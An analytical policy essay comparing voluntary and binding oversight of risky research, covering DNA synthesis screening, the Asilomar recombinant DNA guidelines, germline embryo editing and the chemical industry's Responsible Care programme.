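Checking sequences is now cheap. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, lists three free tools for it. Checking customers costs more because someone has to look up their publications and employers and search sanctions lists. IFP cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so a manual check on a new customer who places a single order would cost 7% to 20% of the price. Repeat customers cost less to check because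 the supplier already knows them.

Screening mostly benefits the public. Investigators would find it hard to trace misused DNA to a manufacturer that kept poor records, so a careless company has little reason to expect blame. Falling prices for synthetic DNA also leave less margin to pay for expert staff.

This explains why the industry has asked for regulation. By July 2024, the consortium had asked Congress to regulate the industry, according to Esvelt's testimony to a Senate committee, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (2024). A mandate would impose the same costs on every supplier. Companies also wanted the government to take over some difficult judgements, such as which sequences are dangerous and which researchers have a legitimate need for them.

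Large companies might also have a less public-spirited motive for supporting a mandate. Mehta and Hopkins warn that a badly designed one could protect established suppliers from competition, because they can absorb the costs of compliance more easily than small suppliers can. Free tools and public standards would reduce that danger. Whatever their motives, the companies that had run a voluntary system for 15 years were telling Congress that the system could not bring in the rest of the market.

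### A test of 38 suppliers

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and two colleagues tested the screening system with the FBI's approval and reported the results in May 2024. They ordered DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people, from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped material they should have questioned. According to DC Journal, the 36 included 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test, and only one company detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. The shipments were legal because suppliers were not required to screen orders.

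By subtraction, 24 of the 25 non-members shipped. The failure rate was therefore 92% for members and 96% for non-members, and one company in either group deciding differently would have eliminated the members' advantage. Consortium membership made no detectable difference on this test.

The consortium called the study misleading. It said the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. Esvelt told the Senate that the companies had little reason to trust the buyer. If the consortium is right, its members may have believed they were supplying a reputable institution, and the test is weak evidence of how they would treat a stranger. If Esvelt is right, they failed to investigate. Members may have followed the protocol in either case, because a company can comply fully with a standard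 that is too weak to catch a particular order.

Later studies tried to settle the matter with more cooperation from the industry. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a project for 2024 and 2025 in which suppliers, law enforcement and security agencies would help design the tests. The IFP essay draws on its writers' work on one such study and their review of evidence from two others, conducted in 2023 and 2024. All three are unpublished, partly to avoid revealing weaknesses. According to the essay, they support the general finding that industry-wide screening is inadequate against a determined buyer.

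Outsiders can't check these findings, and the people reporting them are campaigning for a mandate. But the industry helped develop the studies, which weakens the objection that a hostile outsider set the companies up. There is good reason to believe the general finding, but not any specific failure rate.

Interviews support the same conclusion. In a 2024 study summarised by Epstein and colleagues, Kane and Parker interviewed 18 screening companies and found that they varied widely in how sensitive their methods were and how they monitored their own performance. Kane and Parker attributed this variation to the lack of standardised oversight.

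Voluntary cooperation has also had a success. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft, two DNA suppliers and several other organisations showed that AI protein-design tools could produce harmful sequences that some screening software missed. They also helped develop a software patch, and in a second trial the updated tools flagged 97% of the malicious orders. A regulator would probably have taken much longer. But the patch helps only if a supplier screens its orders.

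### How many suppliers need to screen

The IFP essay, published in June 2026, includes a model that estimates how protection grows with the share of suppliers that screen. Its writers, who work at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, built the model in 2025 with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande. In the essay, "coverage" means the share of companies that screen, whereas the consortium's 80% is a share of capacity.

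The model is a Markov chain, meaning a series of steps in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current one. It follows a person trying to buy dangerous DNA:

1. The person may give up, or the police may intervene, before any order.
2. Otherwise the person looks for a supplier, and succeeds by identifying one that does not screen, by choosing one at random, or by choosing one whose screening fails.
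3. A supplier that catches the attempt may report it to the police.
4. A person who fails but is neither arrested nor discouraged tries again.

A simplified version shows why a little screening achieves so little. Let *c* be the share of suppliers that screen, *e* the chance that screening catches a dangerous order, and *r* the chance that someone who has been caught tries again. A buyer who chooses at random fails on any one attempt with probability *ce*. The chance *P* of eventually succeeding is the chance of succeeding now plus the chance of failing, trying again and succeeding later:

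P = (1 − ce) + ce × r × P, which gives P = (1 − ce) / (1 − r × ce)

The table uses invented values of 90% for *e* and 50% for *r*. In the last column, half of all buyers can identify a supplier that does not screen, if there is one.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Buyer succeeds, choosing at random | Buyer succeeds, if half can identify a non-screener |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 98% |
| 20% | 90% | 95% |
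| 50% | 71% | 85% |
| 80% | 44% | 72% |
| 100% | 18% | 18% |

Raising participation in screening from 10% to 20% lowers the chance of success for a buyer who picks suppliers at random by five percentage points, while raising it from 50% to 80% lowers that chance by 27 points. The gains increase because a buyer who fails once is more likely to run into another supplier that screens. If buyers can tell which suppliers don't screen, most of the benefit is lost unless nearly every supplier takes part.

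In the full model, which also includes deterrence, the curve bends more sharply. IFP reports that patchy screening provides almost no protection, and that protection improves rapidly once 50% to 60% of suppliers screen. It proposes a target of more than 80% by 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) repeated this target in November in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They treat 80% as a goal rather than a threshold, and want 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests.

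The result depends on several assumptions. The published curve covers only gene-length DNA ordered by mail, and leaves out short strands, benchtop machines and pathogens taken from existing stocks. The probabilities are judgements, because there are no known attacks from which to estimate them. The model also assumes that buyers are unsure which suppliers screen. For this reason the paper argues against publishing lists of companies that screen, even though a list would bring those companies customers.

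The essay supports its case for deterrence with the example of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for recovering stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is not quite apt, since in the model even 20% coverage is too little for DNA. One likely reason is that car thieves steal repeatedly, so a small risk per theft adds up, whereas someone seeking a dangerous sequence may need to succeed only once. The broad conclusion is still plausible because it depends on the buyer's freedom to choose a supplier, not on any particular probability. The level of coverage at which screening starts to work is much less certain.

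### The 2024 framework

The United States government first seriously tried to make screening binding through conditions on research funding, which it had long used to enforce guidelines on genetic research. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute had found voluntary compliance widespread, but argued that requiring federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen would give suppliers a strong incentive to do so, because these scientists made up so much of the American market. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI directed the White House science office to write such a condition.

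The office released its framework in April 2024 and a revised version that September. Scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from suppliers that followed it. The Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) lists six actions for suppliers. The first was to attest, either publicly or to both the customer and the funding agency, that they were following the framework. The others were to screen orders, screen customers, report suspicious purchases, keep records and protect their computer systems.

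This moved voluntary screening closer to binding law, but it still relied on self-attestation, as Energy Star once had. The executive order had directed two agencies to develop technical specifications and stress tests, but neither had produced them by the time President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

The framework's first stage was due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. On 5 May, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace it within 90 days. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who were confused about which guidelines applied, or whether any did.

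Even so, the framework seems to have changed some companies' behaviour. IFP describes a German supplier that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to stay eligible for American grants. This is one anecdote, but it shows that a funding condition can affect a company in another country.

### The policy of November 2026

The replacement, NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026. Its biggest change is that screening systems must be verified. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy from "Adherent Suppliers" on a public list that HHS maintains. To qualify, a supplier must screen orders of 50 or more units with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged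 orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years, the same period the consortium chose in 2009.

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both screening systems and suppliers. That would meet the industry's long-standing request that the government define what counts as dangerous. Benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

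The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, which gives universities a reason to supervise purchases. The requirements take effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

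王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding. A separate bill, H.R. 3029, would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's screening work from 2027 to 2031, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The bill, which the House sent to the Senate in July 2026, would not require any supplier to screen.

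The policy's largest gap is that it does not bind privately funded buyers, who carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. More importantly, a person planning an attack may not be a researcher with a grant to lose. The policy protects the public from such a person only if suppliers apply the same checks to everyone, which it encourages but does not require. A supplier with many federally funded customers may find it simpler to screen every order, but one that sells only to private buyers does not have to change its practices.

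Universities need the public list to know which suppliers they may use, but by the reasoning of the IFP model, it also makes unlisted suppliers easier to identify. A law that covered every supplier would remove most of this problem, because a buyer would have to assume that any company in the country might screen orders.

### Bills in Congress and plans abroad

In June 2026 an open letter asked Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment that makes them. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, one of the groups that organised the letter. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity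 Issues* (2026) notes that some members of the gene synthesis consortium also signed. The manufacturers were asking for a rule on their own business. Signing required little of the AI executives because the rule would apply to another industry, although their concern that AI will help more people to misuse biology may well be sincere.

Two bills would do what the letter asked. Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers, whoever is paying (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and is still in committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Both will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January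 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has urged the sponsors to merge the bills and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. Without a statute, a future president could withdraw the November policy, as President Trump withdrew the 2024 framework.

Britain published guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American guidance of 2023 and is also voluntary, but it has since named mandatory screening as a priority. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen. Suppliers would face audits by member states and penalties of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would also mandate screening, but it has stalled in a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

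These plans may cover too few suppliers to bring a substantial benefit under the IFP model. The United States has about 25% of gene-length suppliers and the EU has 11%, so laws that reached only domestic companies would cover about 36%, well below the model's threshold for such a benefit. China has 33% of suppliers and no national screening policy. Some large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, have joined the consortium voluntarily. Others may have to screen to sell to American customers, who buy an estimated 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, but only if Congress extends the rule to foreign companies that sell to private buyers in the United States.

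## Genetic research: guidelines on recombinant DNA and on editing human embryos

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made its grants conditional on safety guidelines for a new kind of experiment using recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. They usually put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Researchers hoped that such bacteria would make insulin and other drugs, but were also terrified of accidentally creating new diseases, according to *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025). Like the 1976 guidelines, the 2026 rule on buying synthetic DNA is a condition of funding.

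The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA grew out of a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, which scientists often cite as proof that they can govern themselves. *Pathogen Security*, an article on laboratory rules, gives the usual account: "By being proactive, scientists avoided restrictive legislation." *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) also uses the history of the first NIH guidelines to argue that self-regulation is feasible.

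### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

In 1970 Paul Berg, a biologist at Stanford, proposed that a graduate student, Janet Mertz, splice DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterial virus and put the result into bacteria. The monkey virus could cause tumours in rodents. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course, an instructor phoned Berg to talk him out of it, and Berg dropped the experiment. But by 1973 two other Californian laboratories had made gene splicing in bacteria practical, and scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards.

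The academy put Berg in charge of a committee, which reported in July 1974. The committee asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, chiefly those that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would copy DNA from tumour viruses. It also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history Cook-Deegan wrote for a presidential commission on bioethics, states that no violations of this voluntary pause are known. That is a good record for a request with no penalty behind it, but the pause lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments. Nobody inspected laboratories for compliance. The scientists also had a selfish reason to be careful, because they would have been the first people infected by any pathogen they created.

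About 150 people attended the Asilomar meeting in February 1975, 60 of them from outside the United States. The 16 reporters among them agreed not to file stories until it was over. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* sets out the two principles the participants adopted. Scientists should treat containment as an essential part of designing an experiment, and the effectiveness of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Most of the paused work could therefore resume, under precautions that varied with the experiment.

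Researchers were worried about regulation as well as safety. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later explanation that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". As soon as the conference ended, the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. Scientists had governed the field purely by their own agreement for only about seven months, from July 1974 to February 1975.

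### How the guidelines worked

The NIH issued the full guidelines in June 1976. At first they bound only research that the NIH funded, and they did not have the status of a statute. Other federal agencies then agreed to impose them on their grantees. In the terms used for the other cases, soft law hardened through a funding condition 16 months after Asilomar.

A scientist planning an experiment had to work through several steps:

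1. Find the level of physical containment that the guidelines assigned to that type of experiment. There were four levels, from an ordinary laboratory with good habits to a sealed one of the kind used for the deadliest viruses.
2. Find the level of biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and carrier DNA unlikely to spread between bacteria. The NIH director had to certify each such combination.
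3. Submit the plan to the institution's biosafety committee, which checked the classification and the facilities.
4. Do without a few types of experiment altogether, because the guidelines prohibited them.

The condition covered all recombinant DNA research at an institution that received NIH support, regardless of who funded the experiment. A university could therefore lose a great deal because of one careless professor, which gave it a reason to supervise all its professors.

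Most of the supervision was local and done by colleagues. GAO's *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), a survey by Congress's auditors, found that nearly every committee had the required two members from outside the institution, but the most common background among those outsiders was genetic engineering. Public health was represented on only about a quarter of committees, though committee chairs thought it the most useful background for an outsider.

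### Known violations

The first known violation took place at the University of California, San Francisco, in early 1977, when several laboratories were racing to clone the gene for insulin. Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the university, heard by telephone that the RAC had approved a promising new piece of carrier DNA, and he started work with it. But the approval was provisional, and the NIH director had not yet certified the DNA. By Cook-Deegan's account, Ullrich learned this at a laboratory meeting on 4 February, nearly a month before he confirmed that he had the rat insulin gene. After the head of the laboratory spoke to the NIH's deputy director, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and cloned the gene again with an inferior carrier that the NIH had by then certified.

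Ullrich's group had thrown away the first mammalian gene ever cloned, in the middle of a race, so the guidelines clearly affected what scientists did. They did less to make scientists candid. The laboratory's directors announced the second cloning at a press conference in May and did not mention the first. The public found out in September from a reporter at *Science*, after the most dangerous months for the bills then before Congress. Investigations by the university and the NIH led to no further action, although a federal judge in a later patent case cast doubt on their findings.

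Martin Cline's violation was far more serious. Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by inserting healthy genes into patients' marrow cells. UCLA's committee on human subjects had been considering his proposal for more than a year, and all four of its outside advisers thought the experiment premature. In July 1980, without waiting for the decision, Cline treated a woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. He had told the Israeli hospital that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he did. The committee rejected the proposal the day after the last treatment. An NIH ethicist heard rumours and telephoned Cline, who denied them. The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story that October.

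The NIH withheld $162,283 in continued funding from one of Cline's grants, attached conditions to his other grants, and required him to get its approval before any further work with human subjects or recombinant DNA. He also resigned as head of his department. Cline appealed the penalty as too harsh, but the health department's board for grant appeals upheld it (GAB 1982). Although he had paid for the experiments themselves with university money and carried them out in other countries, the funding condition still applied to him because he worked at an institution that took NIH money and the NIH had supported the early stages of the work. However, the case against him rested mostly on binding regulations that protect human subjects, and less on the recombinant DNA guidelines.

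There was also a false alarm. In 1977 the environmental group EDF, then pressing for stricter oversight, learned through a freedom of information request that the NIH had no safety agreement on file for a Harvard laboratory. The NIH suspended the laboratory's recombinant DNA grants for five months while it and Harvard investigated. Both found that the laboratory's practices had followed the guidelines throughout. Cook-Deegan calls the case a bureaucratic tangle for which the NIH, Harvard and the head of the laboratory shared responsibility.

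Cook-Deegan counts only two real violations, San Francisco and UCLA, in about 20 years. That is a minimum, because journalists, rumour and an environmental group brought these cases to public notice, not routine inspection. In GAO's survey, 35% of committee chairs at publicly funded institutions thought it at least somewhat likely that someone was, without their knowledge, doing research that needed approval. Montana State University had no biosafety committee until December 1986, although its scientists had been doing recombinant DNA research for years. Six months later one of its professors injected 14 elm trees with genetically altered bacteria, although he had been told that he needed the EPA's permission first, and called it "civil disobedience". The committee decided that the NIH guidelines probably did not apply to his bacteria. The EPA's rules did, but the EPA and the university gave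 him only a warning and a reprimand.

### Companies and cities outside the condition

Companies that took no federal money could ignore the guidelines. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress, reported that most had decided to comply voluntarily. Five years later GAO estimated that about half of the companies doing such research had registered a biosafety committee with the NIH. That participation rate is much higher than any of the nanomaterial programmes achieved, but lower than the briefing suggested. Nothing is known about how carefully the unregistered companies worked.

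The companies that did register reported going further than the institutions that had no choice:

| Committees' answers to GAO in 1987 | Publicly funded institutions | Registered companies |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the health of laboratory staff | 30% | 66% |
| Have adopted stricter rules than the NIH requires | 20% | 50% |
| Have raised containment above the required level | 19% | 36% |
| Think unapproved research at least somewhat likely | 35% | 26% |

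Committee chairs were reporting on their own committees, and only 56 companies replied. The table also compares companies that chose to register with organizations that had to. Companies that chose to register were probably more careful than most, so the figures cannot show that voluntary guidelines work better than compulsory ones.

Some local governments required companies to follow the guidelines, so not all compliance was voluntary. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, temporarily banned recombinant DNA research and then replaced the ban with a local law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required every such experiment in the city to conform strictly to the NIH guidelines, regardless of who funded it. The ordinance therefore covered research in the city that the NIH's funding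 condition did not reach. It needed little work from the council, which could adopt technical rules that the NIH had already written.

Berkeley, Princeton and other towns followed, as did the states of Maryland and New York, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cities seek tight guidelines on genetic engineering*. In 1981 Cambridge added provisions aimed at private firms. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports that the most important one made firms help pay for the staff who would enforce the law. The rules did not drive the industry away. Cambridge Day describes the biotechnology boom that followed, and the city's biosafety committee still exists. But firms had strong reasons to be near two great universities, and similar rules might have driven them away from a less attractive city.

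Congress came close to passing a national law. Members introduced 16 bills in a few years, and in 1977 most observers expected a law to pass and were unsure only about what it would require. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote. The threat of legislation probably helped persuade both universities and companies to follow the guidelines. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, thought scientists who disliked the RAC should consider what Congress was proposing.

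### Relaxing the rules

The original guidelines had no procedure for changing them, and they were not revised until December 1978. That revision created one, with public notice, an open meeting and a decision by the NIH director. Later changes came faster. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments with a weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. It relaxed other requirements in November, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain almost entirely. By 1987 only about a sixth of the research the guidelines had first covered still needed advance approval from a committee.

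Scientists had deliberately set the requirements high while they knew little about the risks, and they lowered them as evidence came in. Tests suggested that the weakened bacteria were safe, biologists found that different species exchange genes in nature, and the early experiments harmed nobody. Revising the requirements in response to evidence is the strongest part of Asilomar's record, and few of the other programmes have done anything like it. The government's guidance on DNA screening, for instance, went 13 years without a revision.

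In 1981 David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The RAC's working group disagreed, and in February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

### Whether Asilomar shows that scientists can govern themselves

The recombinant DNA episode shows that scientists can spot a possible danger before anyone has been hurt, stop work for a few months and write sensible technical rules. Regulators would have struggled to do the same in 1974, when hardly anyone outside the field understood the experiments. It is harder to get people to follow rules that go against their interests, and the scientists had a great deal of help with that.

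The NIH funded much of the work and could withdraw the money. In the early years the field was also small enough that a phone call could stop an experiment. Its leading figures met at the same conferences and sat on the same committees, and Cook-Deegan thinks the damage to Cline's reputation was the greater part of his punishment. Neither condition is easy to reproduce in an industry with private investors and thousands of staff. Both were present in the 1970s, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The companies' response gives a rough indication. About half of them signed up without the funding condition, at a time when they faced a patchwork of local laws and feared a federal one.

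The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that the guidelines prevented one. If they had, one might have expected trouble once the NIH relaxed them, and none came. It is more likely that the experiments were never very dangerous. This also made the rules easy to follow, because each new finding was a reason to loosen them. Cook-Deegan suspects that scientists would have broken heavier or less flexible rules more often. Nobody knows whether molecular biologists would have kept to strict limits for decades if the evidence had shown real danger and the rewards had kept growing.

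### Editing embryos: the same method without the money

Gene therapy of the kind that Cline attempted affects only the patient. A change to an egg, a sperm or an early embryo can pass to the patient's descendants, so scientists call it heritable or germline editing. From the mid-1980s the RAC held that it "will not at present entertain proposals" for such changes. That wording allowed a future committee to consider them, whereas Germany made germline editing a crime.

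The RAC's refusal mattered only to people who needed its approval, and few embryo researchers did, because disputes about abortion have kept federal money out of research on human embryos for most of the period since the 1970s. The research continued in private clinics. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment observed that by refusing to fund the work, the government had given up its most direct means of influencing it. The funding condition behind the recombinant DNA guidelines therefore could not be applied to this research.

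The question became urgent after 2012, when biologists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In April 2015 a Chinese team reported using CRISPR on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December the American, British and Chinese academies held an international summit in Washington. Baltimore chaired it, and he and other veterans of Asilomar explicitly presented that conference as the model.

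The summit's organisers supported laboratory research but said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They named nobody to decide when either condition had been met. At the time of Asilomar, the NIH was ready to turn the scientists' proposals into rules and had a committee and a budget for doing so, but no body was ready to do the same in 2015.

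Expert opinion then shifted a little. In 2017 a committee of the American academies concluded that clinical trials might be permissible after much more research, but only for serious diseases, where there were no reasonable alternatives, and under strict oversight. It did not think these requirements had been met. But researchers can more easily claim to comply with a list of requirements than with a plain refusal.

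In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. The medical case was very weak, because clinics could already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm. A third edited child was born the following year. Several American scientists had known of He's plans, but none alerted the public. Some had urged him to stop, but he went ahead, unlike Berg, who had stopped after a colleague's warning.

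Chinese ministries' 2003 rules forbade using genetically altered embryos for reproduction but set no criminal penalty, so prosecutors had to use the general offence of practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court found that He Jiankui and two colleagues had forged ethical review documents and deliberately evaded the rules. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. The colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended.

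China then wrote the prohibition into law because the voluntary norm had failed there. Its new Civil Code, in force from January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to comply with the law and with ethical standards. In March 2021, an amendment to the criminal code made implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a crime in serious cases, with up to seven years in prison for the worst.

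Cook-Deegan observed in the 1990s that research moratoria "work well in general but may be violated by isolated individuals". That was tolerable for recombinant DNA, since one San Francisco laboratory's lapse endangered nobody. But a single violator in heritable editing can cause the harm that the norm exists to prevent. Three children have edited genes even though nearly every scientist in the field complied with the 2015 statement.

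### Calls for a moratorium and the companies of 2025 and 2026

After He's announcement, experts disagreed about whether to call for a formal moratorium. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called for a moratorium of perhaps five years, during which each government would pledge to permit no clinical use. In 2020, an international commission of the American academies and the Royal Society instead described the evidence scientists would need before a first use, and proposed limiting early uses to serious single-gene diseases. In 2021, a World Health Organization committee recommended a registry of research and a way to report suspected violations. The organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, said that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time".

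In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and other bodies in the field called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members develop treatments for existing patients, and a scandal over embryos could damage that business, so they have a commercial reason to mean what they say. The ten-year term also gives the proposal a review date, which is one of Floridi's signs of a step towards binding law. But the societies have no power over companies that are not members.

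Such companies now exist. Preventive, an American start-up, announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. Origin Genomics, in New York, is testing its methods on cells. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reports that Origin aims to prove that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Neither company has announced a pregnancy. In June, Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, described new research in which scientists edited human embryos at the single-cell stage.

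Evidence about the safety of editing human embryos will be harder to obtain than it was for recombinant DNA. Biologists could test a weakened bacterium in the laboratory within months. No animal fully reproduces human development, so some risks of an edited embryo will appear only in the child or in the child's children.

In the United States, the main obstacle to these companies is a law. Since December 2015, Congress has included a clause in its annual spending legislation that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Without the agency's permission, such a trial is illegal. Unlike the NIH's condition, the clause binds people who have never applied for a grant. But Congress has to renew it every year, and it does not apply to clinics abroad.

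## Chemical plants and nuclear power: two industry programmes founded after disasters

Chemical manufacturers founded Responsible Care after a disaster, and American nuclear utilities likewise founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). These companies do not depend on research grants, so no funder could hold them to a voluntary code. Neither technology was new by then, but Responsible Care allows a comparison between members and non-members that few voluntary programmes do. Economists can make it because American factories must report their toxic emissions and serious accidents to the government whether or not they have joined the programme.

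### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme the next year. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (later the American Chemistry Council), adopted it at the end of the 1980s. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop count versions of it in 45 countries by 2000.

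Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. The industry's polls showed that hardly anyone, apart from people living within a few miles of a plant, distinguished one chemical company from another, so a careful company could not repair its reputation alone. Jennifer Nash, who studied the codes of American trade associations, observes that associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people already distrust or think dangerous.

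As a condition of membership, the association required firms to follow Responsible Care's ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes covered how firms should organise their work but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a firm could in principle comply by using less office paper.

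Firms assessed their own progress in an annual report, which the chief executive signed and sent to the association. The association let every company move at its own pace. It could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law restricts the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on each other. Antitrust law also limits cooperation among AI companies.

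Members were supposed to make their environmental and safety policies public. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, phoned 192 member facilities with nine questions about those policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and that only 17% of those, or about 19 facilities, answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by people from other chemical firms. When the campaigners repeated their test two years later, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

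### Whether members polluted less

In 2000 King and Lenox published an influential test of whether the programme had changed anything. They used data from the Toxic Release Inventory, the federal database to which factories report their emissions. The sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, a participation rate of about 10%. But members were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

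Adding up pounds of emissions would have been misleading, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by the inverse of the amount a firm may spill before it has to report an accident. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then allowed for the size of the plant and what it made:

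relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size and type of product

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers. Firms with high scores were more likely to join Responsible Care, as were large firms and those with well-known names. After 1990, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. This result lost statistical significance when King and Lenox added fixed effects, a method that compares each firm only with itself at other times. But that method could draw only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it was unlikely to detect an effect in either direction. The study is fairly good evidence that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster, and weaker evidence that it slowed their improvement.

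Over the same decade, the industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at their old pace. An association that published only its members' totals could still have presented the decline as a triumph.

A firm's reasons for joining Responsible Care may also affect its emissions, and King and Lenox had limited means of separating that influence from the effect of membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are facts that make a firm more likely to join but do not otherwise influence the plant being studied. For example, a company under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey may join because it has to make improvements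 there anyway. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member's plant although nothing else about it has changed, so plants like this can be used to estimate the effect of membership itself. The method fails if the company copies the New Jersey improvements in Louisiana, but that error would make Responsible Care look better than it was.

They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline.

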